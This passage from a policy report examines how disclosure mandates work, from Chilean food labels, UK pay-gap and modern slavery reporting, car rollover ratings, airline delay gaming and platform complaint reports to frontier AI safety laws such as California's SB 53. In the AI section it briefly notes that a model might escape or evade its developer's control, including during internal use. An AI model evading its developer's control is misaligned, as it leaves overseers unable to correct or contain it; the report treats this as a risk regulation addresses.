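*Single-Threshold Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up covering all kinds of food, found that Walmart's customers bought 9 percent less sugar and 6 percent fewer calories per dollar. The law applied to the whole country at once, leaving no unlabeled region for comparison, but the drop came as soon as the labels appeared. Customers switched to other products of the same kind rather than, for instance, giving up cereal for eggs.

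Manufacturers' responses depended heavily on the product. Virtually all the yogurts above the sugar limit fell below it, but only 5 percent of the cookies did. Yogurt makers can replace sugar with cheap sweeteners, while a cookie needs sugar for bulk and may crumble without it. When Chile tightened the limits in 2018 and 2019, products again clustered below the new limits, though mostly drinks and yogurts.

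### A number for the gender pay gap

Employers in Great Britain with at least 250 staff must publish their gender pay gap every year. A private employer calculates it as of April 5 and has until the following April 4 to publish it, according to Lewis Silkin's *Gender pay gap reporting complete guide* (2026). The headline figure is the difference between men's and women's median hourly pay, as a percentage of men's. If the median man earns £20 an hour and the median woman £18, the gap is 10 percent. Employers must also report the gap in mean pay, the gap in bonuses, and the share of women in each quarter of the pay scale.

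The figures appear on a government website as well as the employer's own, and newspapers have used them to name the worst employers in each industry. Employers face no penalty for having a large gap, but those that fail to publish can face an unlimited fine. In a survey before the law took effect, only a third of firms had ever calculated their gap, and 3 percent had made it public.

Blundell, Duchini and colleagues (2024), in *Pay Transparency and Gender Equality*, used the 250-employee cutoff to estimate the law's effects. A firm with 260 employees is much like one with 240, but only the larger firm must publish. If pay on both sides of the cutoff followed the same trend until publication began in 2018 and then diverged, the law is the most likely explanation.

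The researchers compared people working for firms with 200 to 300 employees between 2013 and 2021, using an official survey of 1 percent of the workforce. They classified each firm by its size in 2015, before the new duty, so that a firm that later shrank to 249 employees to avoid publishing would still count as covered by the law.

Before the law, women in the firms that would have to publish earned 16 percent less per hour than men. The law narrowed that gap by about 3 percentage points, or 19 percent. Almost all of this came from slower growth in men's pay, which ended up 2.9 percent lower than it would have been without the law. Men's pay grew more slowly because their bonuses increased less and, in 2019, they got fewer promotions. The researchers found no effect on women's pay.

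Women's pay may have risen without the study detecting it. Firms on both sides of the cutoff compete for the same workers, so a pay rise at one firm could force others to match it, and the comparison would show no difference. Blundell and colleagues looked for signs of this in the smaller firms and found none, though they say the check is not conclusive.

The main estimate is based on people who stayed with the same employer. When the researchers also accounted for people joining and leaving, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant. It is therefore less certain that the law narrowed the gap across a firm's whole workforce, which is what the firm has to report. In the published figures, the average employer's median gap was 12 percent in the first year and stayed between 12 and 13 percent afterwards. This suggests that any improvement across all large employers was modest,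 though it does not refute the study, because the gap might have widened without the law.

The UK government's five-year review of the regulations cites two analyses, which put the reduction at 14 and 19 percent. These were early versions of work that Blundell, Duchini and their colleagues later combined, so they aren't independent confirmation.

Concern about reputation may explain why employers reacted. In surveys, women and employees viewed firms with larger published gaps less favorably, and firms that had spent more on advertising before the law seem to have narrowed their gaps more. Evidence from other countries is mixed. In Austria, where firms give pay figures only to their own employees, researchers found no effect on the gap. In Denmark, where firms also keep the figures internal, men's pay growth slowed much as it did in Britain.

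### Modern slavery statements

Section 54 of the UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 lets companies describe their efforts against slavery and human trafficking in their own words. Companies that do business in the UK and have an annual turnover of at least £36 million must publish a yearly statement of what they have done to keep both out of their business and supply chains. The board must approve the statement, a director must sign it, and the company's homepage must link to it.

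The act suggests topics for the statement but does not require any of them, and a company that has done nothing can comply by saying so. If a company publishes no statement, a minister can ask a court to order it to publish one. In July 2026, the law firm Linklaters knew of no case in which a minister had done this (*ESG Quick Guide UK Modern Slavery Act 2015 modern slavery statements*, 2026).

Many companies did not meet even these requirements. In March 2017, only 13 percent of more than 1,500 statements met all three formal conditions, according to Board Agenda's *UK modern slavery reporting* (2017). *Modern Slavery Act Five Years of Reporting* (2021), a campaign group's review of 16,000 statements, put persistent non-compliance at 40 percent of companies. The UK government's *Independent review of the Modern Slavery Act 2015 second interim report* estimated that over a third of eligible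 firms were not complying. Businesses and campaigners told the reviewers that the main reasons were weak enforcement and confusion about the rules.

In *A look at organizational commitment to eradicating modern slavery*, Carle and Brewer examined more than 30,000 entries in the government's registry from 2020 to 2022 and found that statements became more robust after regulators contacted companies. But they measured what companies wrote, and a company can improve its statement by hiring a better writer, without inspecting its factories.

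There is much less evidence about what companies did. The campaign group's report found no significant improvement in the policies, practice or performance of the vast majority of companies. It based this on the statements themselves, so it could have missed changes that companies did not describe, and it had no comparison group of similar companies that the law didn't cover. The act may have had little effect on working conditions, but these audits can't establish that.

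Readers also cannot easily tell a careful company from a careless one by its statement. The UK government's guidance *Transparency in supply chains* warns that businesses that find no cases of modern slavery are "probably not looking hard enough". A company that investigates thoroughly may therefore have more abuses to report than a competitor that never looks. If readers assume that the company with more cases is worse, the law gives companies a reason not to look.

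The UK government promised in its *Government response to transparency in supply chains consultation* (2020) to make certain topics compulsory "when parliamentary time allows". It introduced the necessary bill in June 2026. The House of Commons passed the bill by 290 to 94 in November, according to Business Standard's *UK passes Immigration Bill*, and it went to the House of Lords.

Companies would have to describe the risks in their supply chains, their checks on suppliers, their training and whether any of it had worked. If they had done nothing under one of the headings, they would have to explain why. The bill would also allow fines of up to £1 million or 1 percent of turnover, whichever is greater, according to Mondaq's *Reform Of UK Modern Slavery Act's Supply Chain Reporting Regime*. The fines would require further regulations.

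The government has also decided that reporting is not enough. In a ministerial statement that November, *Responsible Business Conduct*, Sarwar (2026) called the existing framework "overly reliant on voluntary action and reporting measures". He announced a separate law that would make businesses with a turnover above £350 million identify and address abuses in their supply chains. This would be conventional regulation, since businesses would have to act as well as publish. The government hopes it will apply from December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *UK Government Confirms Plans for Mandatory Human Rights Due Diligence*.

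### How much of the difference is due to format?

The results are roughly consistent with the idea that comparability matters. A shopper can compare two cereals at a glance, and a journalist can rank thousands of employers by their pay gap. But comparing two modern slavery statements means reading both, and they may not cover the same topics. A company with a weak statement therefore has little reason to fear that anyone will notice its competitors' are better.

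A statement is also the easiest of the three to improve without changing anything else. To lose a warning, a Chilean cereal manufacturer has to get its sugar below the limit or print a false figure on the package. The researchers took their data from the packages, so they would not have caught a false figure. Restaurant scores in Los Angeles also clustered at a cutoff, but probably because inspectors were generous.

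But the three policies differ in much more than format. Shoppers have a stake in their diet and employees in their pay, while the victims of forced labor may be thousands of miles from anyone who reads the statement. Employers can be fined without limit for not publishing a pay gap, but nobody seems to have enforced the duty to publish a modern slavery statement. Without enforcement, a mandatory number might have done just as badly as the statements did.

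Improvement is also easier for some disclosers than for others. A manufacturer controls its recipes and an employer controls its payroll, but a retailer may not know who supplies its suppliers. This difference can matter a lot. In Chile, yogurts and cookies carried the same warnings under the same law, but manufacturers responded very differently.

The best evidence that format itself matters also comes from Chile. Packages already had a table of nutritional facts before 2016, so the warnings mostly repeated available information, yet sales and recipes still changed. Restrictions on advertising and school sales began at the same time, so the warnings may not explain all of the change, but this comparison at least keeps the product and the country the same. A similar test for modern slavery would require some companies to publish standardized figures, let others keep writing statements, and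 then inspect the suppliers of both groups.

### When a simple measure points the wrong way

A standardized number makes disclosers easier to compare, but it can also reward the wrong decision. Suppose a firm pays all its managers £30 an hour and all its assistants £15, whatever their sex. It has 40 male and 20 female managers, and 20 assistants of each sex. Men earn £25 on average and women £22.50, a gap of 10 percent.

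The firm now needs 20 more assistants. If it hires women, women's average pay falls to £20 and the gap doubles to 20 percent. If it hires men, men's average pay falls to £22.50 and the gap disappears. The firm looks best if it hires only men, although nobody's hourly rate or promotion prospects have changed. These numbers are invented, but the official average works the same way. Blundell and colleagues note that figures for each occupation would make the causes of a gap clearer.

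The real employers in their study narrowed the gap mainly by holding back men's pay. A gap reported as a percentage shrinks whether an employer holds back men's pay or raises women's, and holding back pay is cheaper. Whether the law worked depends on its aim, since it made pay somewhat more equal but there is no sign that it made women better off.

Chile's warnings have a similar gap, because sweeteners don't count toward any of the four limits. A manufacturer that replaces the sugar in a yogurt with sweetener has not gamed the measure, since the yogurt does contain less sugar. But the law gives the manufacturer no reason to consider whether the replacement is good for people.

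Requiring companies to publish how many cases of forced labor they have found would be worse than requiring no number, because the companies that looked hardest would appear to have the worst records. Governments may have good reason to let companies use their own words when a risk is this hard to measure, as they do with the safety frameworks of frontier AI developers.

The British bill would fix the headings to make statements easier to compare, but leave the rest to the company. When the UK government consulted on this idea, 78 percent of respondents thought compulsory topics would encourage organizations to take effective action. Others warned of a "tick-box" approach, in which a company could write something under every heading without changing its supply chain.

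## How have small groups of large firms responded to disclosure mandates?

A restaurant or medium-sized employer that publishes a bad figure may escape notice because thousands of others publish figures too. Carmakers, airlines and social media companies are much less likely to escape notice, because each has only a few large rivals and journalists know them all. They also have engineers, lawyers and lobbyists, which give them more ways than a restaurant owner has to respond to a disclosure law, including changing what the law measures.

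### Rollover ratings for cars

The US rollover ratings came out of a scandal involving Firestone and Ford. In February 2000, a Houston television station reported on lawsuits that blamed thirty deaths on exploding Firestone tires and on the Ford Explorers that rolled over when the tires failed. Firestone recalled 6.5 million tires six months later. The final death toll was 271. According to Fung and colleagues, company documents indicated that both firms had known about the pattern of fatal accidents but had not warned drivers.

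The Senate's investigation found a wider problem with sport utility vehicles (SUVs). Many people had bought them because they thought them safer than ordinary cars, but SUVs were more likely to roll over, and some models were much worse than others. Rollovers made up less than 4 percent of accidents but caused nearly a third of deaths in cars. In November 2000, Congress passed a law to give buyers a rollover rating for every new model, which let it avoid the contentious question of how to require safer designs.

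Regulators calculated the first rollover star ratings from the height of a vehicle's center of gravity and the distance between its left and right wheels, because a tall, narrow vehicle tips over more easily. Thirty SUV models got one or two stars in 2001, and only one got four. By 2005, only one model had as few as two stars, and 24 had four.

A design cycle lasted three to four years, so a company that wanted a better rating in 2005 had to start work almost as soon as the first ratings appeared, before it could see whether sales fell. Buyers were also unlikely to come across the ratings by chance, because carmakers did not have to put them on showroom stickers until September 2007. If the ratings did lead to redesign, it was probably because carmakers expected buyers to react.

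Factors other than the ratings may also explain the change. Ford and Firestone faced lawsuits from injured passengers and bereaved families, and every other SUV maker could see what a similar defect might cost. Carmakers had also begun to build SUVs on the frames of ordinary cars, which sit lower, before the ratings existed. Regulators added a driving test to the formula in 2004, so stars from 2001 and 2005 are not quite comparable. Fung and colleagues compare the ratings before and after, but every new model was subject to them, so there is no similar group of unrated cars to show what would have happened anyway.

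They also credit the stars, together with the publicity about rollovers, with speeding up the introduction of stability control, which detects when a driver is losing control and brakes automatically to correct it. Fewer than 5 percent of new vehicles had it in 2000, compared with 20 percent in 2005. But stability control does not make a vehicle lower or wider, so it could not have earned extra stars under the original formula. Carmakers must have had other reasons to install it, such as preventing crashes, avoiding lawsuits or having something to advertise. The change therefore looks less like gaming, but it is also harder to attribute to the ratings.

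In 2005, Congress told regulators to set minimum standards to reduce rollovers, after the industry had lobbied against such standards for a generation. Fung and colleagues think this became possible because carmakers were already adopting stability control voluntarily. Regulators later made it compulsory on all new cars by the 2012 model year, so improvements since then are weak evidence of disclosure's effect. The rollover ratings may have had their largest effect by weakening the industry's case against ordinary regulation.

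### Airlines and the 15-minute cutoff

The evidence about airlines is much better because they report every flight. Since September 1987, the US Department of Transportation has required large airlines to report their delays, and it ranks them every month by the share of flights that arrive on time. A flight counts as late if it reaches the gate 15 minutes or more behind schedule, and a 15-minute delay counts the same as a three-hour one. The easiest way for an airline to move up the ranking is therefore to save a minute or two on flights that would otherwise just miss the cutoff.

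In *Quality Disclosure and Gaming*, Forbes, Lederman and Tombe (2011) looked for gaming in the airlines' own records. They concentrated on the few minutes between landing and arrival at the gate, because by then the staff know almost exactly how late a flight will be. For example, a flight that is due at 4:30, lands at 4:39 and normally takes six minutes to reach the gate will be 15 minutes late unless the staff speed it up.

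The researchers made this prediction for about three million flights between 1995 and 1998. They then compared flights by the same airline into the same airport on the same day, so that bad weather or a crowded airport would affect all of them. An airline would have most reason to hurry its most delayed flights if it wanted to spare passengers long delays, but would hurry the flights closest to the cutoff if it wanted to improve its ranking.

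Continental hurried flights near the cutoff. Its planes that were about to be 15 minutes late took about 13 percent less time to reach the gate than those less than 10 minutes late, a saving of about 47 seconds on an average of six minutes. Very late flights were sped up less. About 20 percent of Continental's flights normally arrived exactly one minute earlier than predicted, but the share was 11 percentage points higher for flights about to be late. TWA did much the same from 1996, but not before. In simulations, time savings like these could lift an airline at least one place in the ranking.

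Continental and TWA both began to pay their employees for a good ranking. Continental, which had the worst record of the ten reporting airlines in 1994, announced in February 1995 that every full-time employee would get $65 for each month in which it finished in the top five. Staff earned the bonus in ten of the first twelve months. TWA introduced a similar bonus in June 1996, and its staff earned it in four of the first twelve months.

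Three more airlines tried bonuses later: American in 2003, US Airways in 2005 and United in 2009. Forbes and colleagues found no sign that staff at these airlines rushed flights near the cutoff. These bonuses were much harder to win, because the airline had to finish first or, in some cases, second. More airlines also had to report by then. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Airline On-Time Performance and Causes of Flight Delays* lists 18 with at least 1 percent of domestic passenger revenue, the threshold for compulsory reporting. Hawaiian or Aloha, which mostly used uncongested airports, held first place in 98 percent of the months from November 2003 to the end of 2010. Employees at American and US Airways earned no bonuses in the first year.

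The success of the early bonuses is a little surprising. The airlines together operated about 500,000 flights a month, according to the American Economic Association's *How do firms respond to quality disclosure requirements?* (2015), so one gate crew had almost no chance of changing the ranking and could leave the effort to others. Continental had also lengthened the time between flights and replaced or moved the senior manager at every airport, so the bonus may have worked partly because employees could see that their managers cared about the ranking.

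These other reforms probably produced some real improvement. Forbes and colleagues cite an earlier study that found Continental's departure delays fell overall after the bonus began. An airline can become more punctual and still manipulate the figures at the margin.

Fung and colleagues' account of how disclosers respond concentrates on managers, but the airline case shows that other employees matter too. An airline executive may care a great deal about the ranking, but only the staff at the airport can get a particular plane to its gate a minute sooner. In a large firm, the pressure from disclosure has to reach the people who do the work, and their response depends on how the firm rewards them.

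### Who holds the stopwatch?

The 2011 version of Forbes, Lederman and Tombe's *Quality Disclosure Programs and Internal Organizational Practices* concluded that airlines without bonuses did not manipulate arrivals near the cutoff, but its sample left out Southwest, Alaska and America West, whose staff recorded arrival times by hand. The version published in 2015 found that airlines responded in different ways, and its online appendix gives results for all ten airlines that had to report between 1995 and 2000.

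The table below covers flights predicted to arrive 16 minutes late, which had to make up two minutes to count as on time. The last column shows how much more likely they were to arrive exactly two minutes earlier than predicted, compared with the same airline's flights that were less than 10 minutes late.

| Airline | How it recorded arrivals | Bonus for ranking | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
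| Southwest | By hand | No | 13.7 |
| Continental | Mixed | Yes | 12.0 |
| TWA | Mixed | Yes, from 1996 | 11.9 |
| America West | By hand | No | 5.8 |
| Alaska | By hand | No | 4.9 |
| Delta | Mixed | No | 2.6 |
| Northwest | Automatically | No | 2.4 |
| American | Automatically | No | 1.8 |
| United | Automatically | No | 1.3 |
| US Airways | Automatically | No | 1.2 |

Southwest showed the largest effect, although it paid no bonus. Its staff seem to have rounded arrival times. A typical Southwest plane was recorded as arriving at exactly the scheduled minute on nearly 12 percent of its flights, compared with 3 or 4 percent at the airlines with automatic systems. But honest rounding to the nearest five minutes would turn a 16-minute delay into 15, which is still late. The 2011 paper's graph of all ten airlines' delays has spikes at most multiples of five, but the spike that should be at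 15 is at 14. Southwest accounts for much of this pattern.

In a later sample, from 2002 to 2008, the effect disappeared once Southwest began recording its arrivals automatically. The simplest explanation is that the effect had come from someone writing down arrival times that were too early, not from planes reaching the gate sooner.

At Continental and TWA, at least some of the change was real. Both airlines had some planes whose times were reported by hand and some whose times were not, and Forbes and colleagues guessed which were which from how often a plane appeared to be exactly on time. The effect was larger for the planes they identified as hand-reported, but also clear for the others. Passengers on a hurried flight gained less than a minute on average. The researchers found no evidence that other flights suffered, although they could not rule out that ground crews neglected some of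 them.

An airline can also change what counts as late, because it sets the schedule against which its punctuality is measured, as Forbes, Lederman and Wither (2019) point out in *Quality disclosure when firms set their own quality targets*. A flight counts as late if it arrives 15 or more minutes after its scheduled time. If a flight usually takes 130 minutes, an airline that schedules 110 minutes for it will usually be late, while one that schedules 120 will usually be on time. Lengthening the schedule is not pure gaming, because it gives passengers a more realistic arrival time. But according to the 2011 paper, longer schedules mean fewer flights per aircraft and can raise the wage bill, since a typical contract pays crews for the scheduled time or the actual time, whichever is longer.

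### Complaints about social media posts

A social media company can influence the number of complaints it must disclose by making it easier or harder to complain. Germany discovered this with its Network Enforcement Act of 2017 (NetzDG), which required large platforms to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint and to publish a report on complaints every six months.

In the first full reports, which covered the first half of 2018, YouTube and Twitter each reported more than 200,000 complaints, while Facebook reported fewer than 2,000. YouTube and Twitter had built the legal complaint into their ordinary flagging tools. When users flagged a post with Facebook's ordinary button, Facebook checked it against its own rules. To complain under the German law, they had to find a separate form. Few people found it, and Facebook's report counted only the complaints submitted through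 it.

Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million in July 2019 for an incomplete report. The office said that the complaint form was too hard to find and that the low number of complaints gave the public a distorted picture of how much illegal content was on the site. Facebook disputed this. The fine was trivial for a company of its size, but the case shows how quickly an odd figure stands out among three well-known firms. The complaint counts were also limited as a standard measure, because each company had decided for itself what users had to do to make a complaint.

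The European Union's Digital Services Act has since largely replaced the German law. It requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to report on how they moderate content. Every year, they must also assess the "systemic risks" of their services, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, and pay for an independent audit. They publish versions of the risk assessments and audit reports, the first of which appeared in late 2024. A company that breaks the law can be fined up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover.

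The early reports on moderation were hard to compare because they used different categories, so the European Commission drew up a common template. Companies had to use it to collect data from July 2025 and publish their first reports based on it in early 2026. The template standardizes the figures companies report, but companies still design the tools people use to submit complaints. In October 2025, the Commission reached a preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram made it unnecessarily difficult to report illegal content. A similar problem had arisen in Germany, where Facebook published its first report seven years earlier.

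The European Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act in December 2025, when it ordered X, formerly Twitter, to pay €120 million. Two of its three complaints concerned disclosure. The Commission said that X kept an inadequate public archive of advertisements and obstructed researchers who wanted access to public data. The third complaint was that X misled users by selling the blue check marks that had once shown an account was authentic. In February 2026, the Commission took the preliminary view that TikTok had not properly assessed how features such as endless scrolling could harm its users.

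These cases show that a regulator is reading the documents and willing to act on them, which nobody seems to have done with modern slavery statements in Britain. They are much weaker evidence that publication makes platforms safer, because the act also requires companies to reduce the risks they identify. A platform that changes a harmful feature may be obeying that duty rather than responding to readers of its report. The number of deleted posts can also rise either because the company is more careful or because more people are posting illegal material.

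### Why disclosure rules improve or decay

Each of these regimes gave large companies a reason to lobby for weaker rules. *What Makes Transparency Sustainable?*, the fifth chapter of Fung, Graham and Weil's book, argues that such lobbying tends to weaken disclosure laws over time, because the costs fall on a few organized disclosers while the benefits are spread among many users who each gain only a little. A food company knows what a new label will cost it, but few shoppers would go to a hearing to defend the label. The argument comes from the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who thought it surprising that such laws ever pass.

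Disclosure mandates usually pass after a scandal, when the public is paying attention, but those who must disclose stay involved after the public loses interest. Sometimes they win before the law takes effect. Cattle ranchers helped keep fresh meat out of the 1990 law on nutrition labels, although red meat was a major source of the fats the law was meant to help people avoid. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine called for a national system for disclosing medical mistakes, but doctors' and hospitals' associations opposed public reports on individual hospitals, and the plan failed.

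The law requiring unions to disclose their finances is an example of a neglected mandate. Congress passed it in 1959, after Senate hearings on corruption, so that members could see how their leaders spent their money. Until 2000, members had to visit a government office or pay for copies to see the reports, which typically ran to well over a hundred pages. In 1999, the Labor Department answered about 8,000 requests from all sources, although the law covered unions with 13 million members. About a quarter of reports were not filed on time. When the government demanded more detail in 2003, the support came from business groups rather than union members, and some people suspected that the aim was to make it harder to organize workers.

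Fung and colleagues call a policy "sustainable" if the information gets broader and more accurate over time and more people use it. They find that this happens when something upsets the usual balance of costs and benefits:

- Intermediaries can organize scattered users. The community groups that used American mortgage data against banks also lobbied for more of it, and helped to win the 1989 expansion of the law.
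- A new crisis can revive public interest. American companies did not even have to say which accounting methods they used until 1963. The rules became stricter after conglomerates' share prices collapsed at the end of that decade, and again after the Enron scandal.
- Some disclosers may decide that they benefit. Coca-Cola announced in 2002 that it would count executives' stock options as an expense. This lowered its reported profit but appealed to worried investors, and it gave Coca-Cola a reason to want the same rule for everyone. In Los Angeles, restaurant associations that had fought hygiene grades later opposed exemptions for some of their competitors.

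The chapter is more convincing about why disclosure laws survive than about whether they do any good. By its own account, the color-coded terrorism alerts became somewhat more accurate, but most people still ignored them. A disclosure law can gain more pages, more data and a better website without changing what the disclosers do.

Small groups of firms organize most easily, so disclosure laws might be expected to fare worst in industries with only a few firms. Carmakers did hold off a rollover standard for a generation. But the rollover rating system improved after it was introduced, partly because Congress had required the improvement in the original law. Congress told regulators to develop a road test and ordered the National Academy of Sciences to study how, so supporters did not have to argue for it again after the Firestone scandal faded.

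Airlines at first had to report only scheduled and actual times, cancellations and diversions. From 1995 they also had to report each plane's taxiing time and tail number, from 2002 the causes of delays, and from 2008 long waits on the tarmac. Forbes and colleagues could not have detected gaming without the details added in 1995. A law that requires firms to disclose the underlying records as well as the headline figure lets outsiders check for gaming, even if ordinary passengers never look at those records.

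A small group may also be easier to divide than Wilson's argument suggests. If one company in a group of five decides that stricter disclosure suits it, the other four can no longer claim to speak for the industry, whereas a single dissenter among thousands of restaurants would hardly matter.

When only a few firms disclose, it is hard to work out why one has done badly, even though it is easy to see which one has. The evidence that bonuses encouraged gaming comes mainly from two airlines, one of which was changing its management and schedule at the same time. A ranking of a few firms can also stop motivating the others if one firm is unbeatable. Once Hawaiian was almost certain to come first, a bonus for first place gave US Airways employees no reason to hurry, whether to help passengers or to improve the airline's ranking.

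## Can anyone act on what frontier AI developers must disclose?

There are about as few frontier AI developers as large airlines, and journalists follow them at least as closely. If each developer had to publish the same safety figure every month, a bad figure would be hard to hide. Under the new laws, each developer instead explains in its own words how it guards against a catastrophe, and some of the most revealing information goes only to government officials.

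California passed the first American law of this kind, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share much of its wording. The table summarizes the duties of the largest developers as of December 2026. It draws on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the California law. Information on the Illinois penalties comes from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The last column covers the EU AI Act and the code of practice that developers can sign to show they comply with the Act.

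| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Open to the public | Safety framework, and a transparency report with each new model | Same as California | Same as California, plus a redacted audit report every year | Summary of training data, and summaries of safety documents where needed to assess or reduce risk |
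| Officials only | Safety incidents, and summaries of risks from internal use | Same as California | Same as California | Full safety framework, model reports and serious incidents |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

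The heaviest duties in the three states fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The laws address catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. In the incident, the model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

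A safety framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it protects the model from theft. The developer must also follow its framework, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty if it does not, although the developer writes the commitments itself. This requirement goes further than targeted transparency, which leaves the discloser free not to change its behavior.

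Illinois is the first state to make developers hire an independent auditor, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. California has since adopted two laws that create a framework for auditing AI systems and a state register of auditors, as CBS News reports in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

### Could Congress override the state laws?

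As of early December 2026, Congress had not overridden these state laws, though several proposals would do so. A December 2025 executive order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Federal Trade Commission later argued in a proposed policy statement that federal rules already displace some of them. Neither the order nor the policy statement is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes.

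The most relevant bill is the FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House introduced in July 2026. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the three state laws. In November, one of its sponsors published an outline that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. She had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). So the state laws stand for now, but developers deciding how much to invest in complying with them can't be sure how long they will last.

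### The case for disclosure

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter AI safety bill in September 2024 and asked three scholars to advise the state on what to do instead. The result, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), did not endorse any particular bill, but SB 53 cites its principles with approval.

Bommasani and colleagues start from the premise that developers know more about their models than everyone else does. They find that the industry has not settled on what it should publish, and they describe "systemic opacity in key areas", such as where developers get their data, how they test models before release and what happens afterwards. Better information could help consumers, the public and future policymakers make decisions, and encourage developers to compete on safety.

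They also argue that governments should "trust but verify" rather than simply take developers at their word. Companies would publish information under clear standards, and outside testers, whistleblowers and an incident-reporting system would provide a check on it. Some of the problems revealed might fall under a regulator's existing powers, and others would show where new powers were needed.

This is a reasonable case for disclosure when experts disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are, as Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge they do. A legislature that does not know which safeguards work would struggle to require the right ones. But much of the case is about learning, and a government could learn a great deal from confidential reports. The case for publication also depends on someone outside government reading the documents and doing something that matters to the developers.

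### Can readers compare the documents?

SB 53 says the public needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The law standardizes the topics but leaves most of the measurements to the developers.

When a developer releases a new model, its transparency report must give seven basic facts, including the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Readers can easily compare these facts, but they learn almost nothing from them about whether the model is dangerous. The largest developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their safety framework. These summaries are much more important, but they are hard to compare because each developer assesses its models under its own framework, with thresholds it has defined itself.

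The laws let a developer meet the requirement with a system card, but such a document can be hard to use. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May 2025, before SB 53 passed, was about 120 pages long. Some of its tests used problems from SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of real software bugs on which other developers also reported results. But Anthropic used only a subset of the harder problems for its risk assessment, so even those scores were not directly comparable with theirs.

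The main conclusion was even harder to compare. Anthropic released Opus 4 with the protections of its "AI Safety Level 3", because it could not rule out that the model needed them, and released Sonnet 4 under Level 2. OpenAI used a different scale, whose top two levels were "High" and "Critical". Both companies' definitions for biological weapons depended on how much a model would help someone with basic technical training, so Level 3 and High were roughly similar. But each company chose its own tests and decided what result would be worrying, so a buyer could not tell from the labels which company's model was safer or which company was more cautious.

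Illinois will require the summaries in a machine-readable format, which should help researchers collect them and track changes. But the format will not make the measures comparable, because different developers' results will still have no common scale.

Legislators may have been right to let the companies choose their own measures for now, because there is no agreed way to measure how close a model is to helping someone make a weapon. But as a result, most readers will need an intermediary to explain the documents.

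### Do the documents arrive in time?

A developer must review its safety framework at least once a year, but new models come out much more often. Bommasani and colleagues listed Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the most capable models in March 2025. Anthropic released Opus 4 that May, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November. A developer could meet the annual minimum and still apply the same framework to three or four generations of its models.

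A developer may update its framework sooner, and has 30 days after an important change to publish the new version and explain the change. It could therefore relax a rule on the first of the month, release a model under the new rule on the tenth, and publish its explanation on the thirtieth. Readers would learn the results of the model's risk assessment on the tenth, but might have to wait nearly three weeks to learn why the developer changed the rule.

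The transparency report is better timed for customers because the developer must publish it no later than the model's release, so they can read it before deciding whether to buy access. This timing doesn't help anyone who wants to stop the release of a dangerous model, since the developer may publish the report at the moment of release.

Some of the risk also arises before release, when developers use their newest models internally. The laws recognize that a model might evade its developer's control during this use. But internal use does not count as deployment, so the developer does not have to publish a transparency report, and customers and journalists may not know that the model exists. Instead, the developer sends officials a confidential summary of any assessment of these risks, normally every three months.

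The pace of change affects legislators too. At a debate in December 2026, Utah state representative Doug Fiefia objected to a proposed federal provision that would override state rules for three years, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

### Who could use the information?

The table below rates the disclosures on value, compatibility and comprehensibility for seven groups, and a separate column shows what each group could do in response. The ratings are judgments based on the wording of the laws and each group's situation, not on a survey.

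| User | Value | What they could do | Timing | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business customers | Low to moderate | Switch among a few developers | Good | Moderate for large firms |
| Consumers | Low | Switch or stop using the product | Good | Low |
| Investors | Moderate | Sell, or press managers | Moderate | Moderate, with analysts' help |
| Insurers | Moderate to high | Charge more or refuse cover | Moderate | Low without records of past losses |
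| Employees | High for some | Object, report or resign | Good | High |
| Researchers and journalists | High | Publicize problems | Often late | High, but hard to verify |
| Governments | High | Depends on their legal powers | Mixed | Moderate |

**Business customers** have little reason to act on these disclosures, even when they can understand them. A large bank can hire someone to read a system card, much as companies used safety data sheets to choose chemicals. But a company that bought a safer solvent reduced the chance of an accident on its own premises, whereas a bank that uses a model to summarize contracts gains very little if the model refuses to help someone else make nerve gas. The bank cares more about price, accuracy and whether its data will leak, and the state laws do not require developers to publish much about those.

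The bank has more reason to care about the risk that a model will act on its own, for example by attacking computer systems the bank uses. But it can choose only among a handful of developers with comparable models, and the one with the best safety record may not have the best product.

**Consumers** have less reason to read the documents and less ability to understand them. In a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians cited by Bommasani and colleagues, 27 percent described themselves as optimistic about generative AI and 11 percent as excited, while 31 percent were worried and 17 percent pessimistic. But someone who is worried about AI in general does not learn from a system card which chatbot to avoid.

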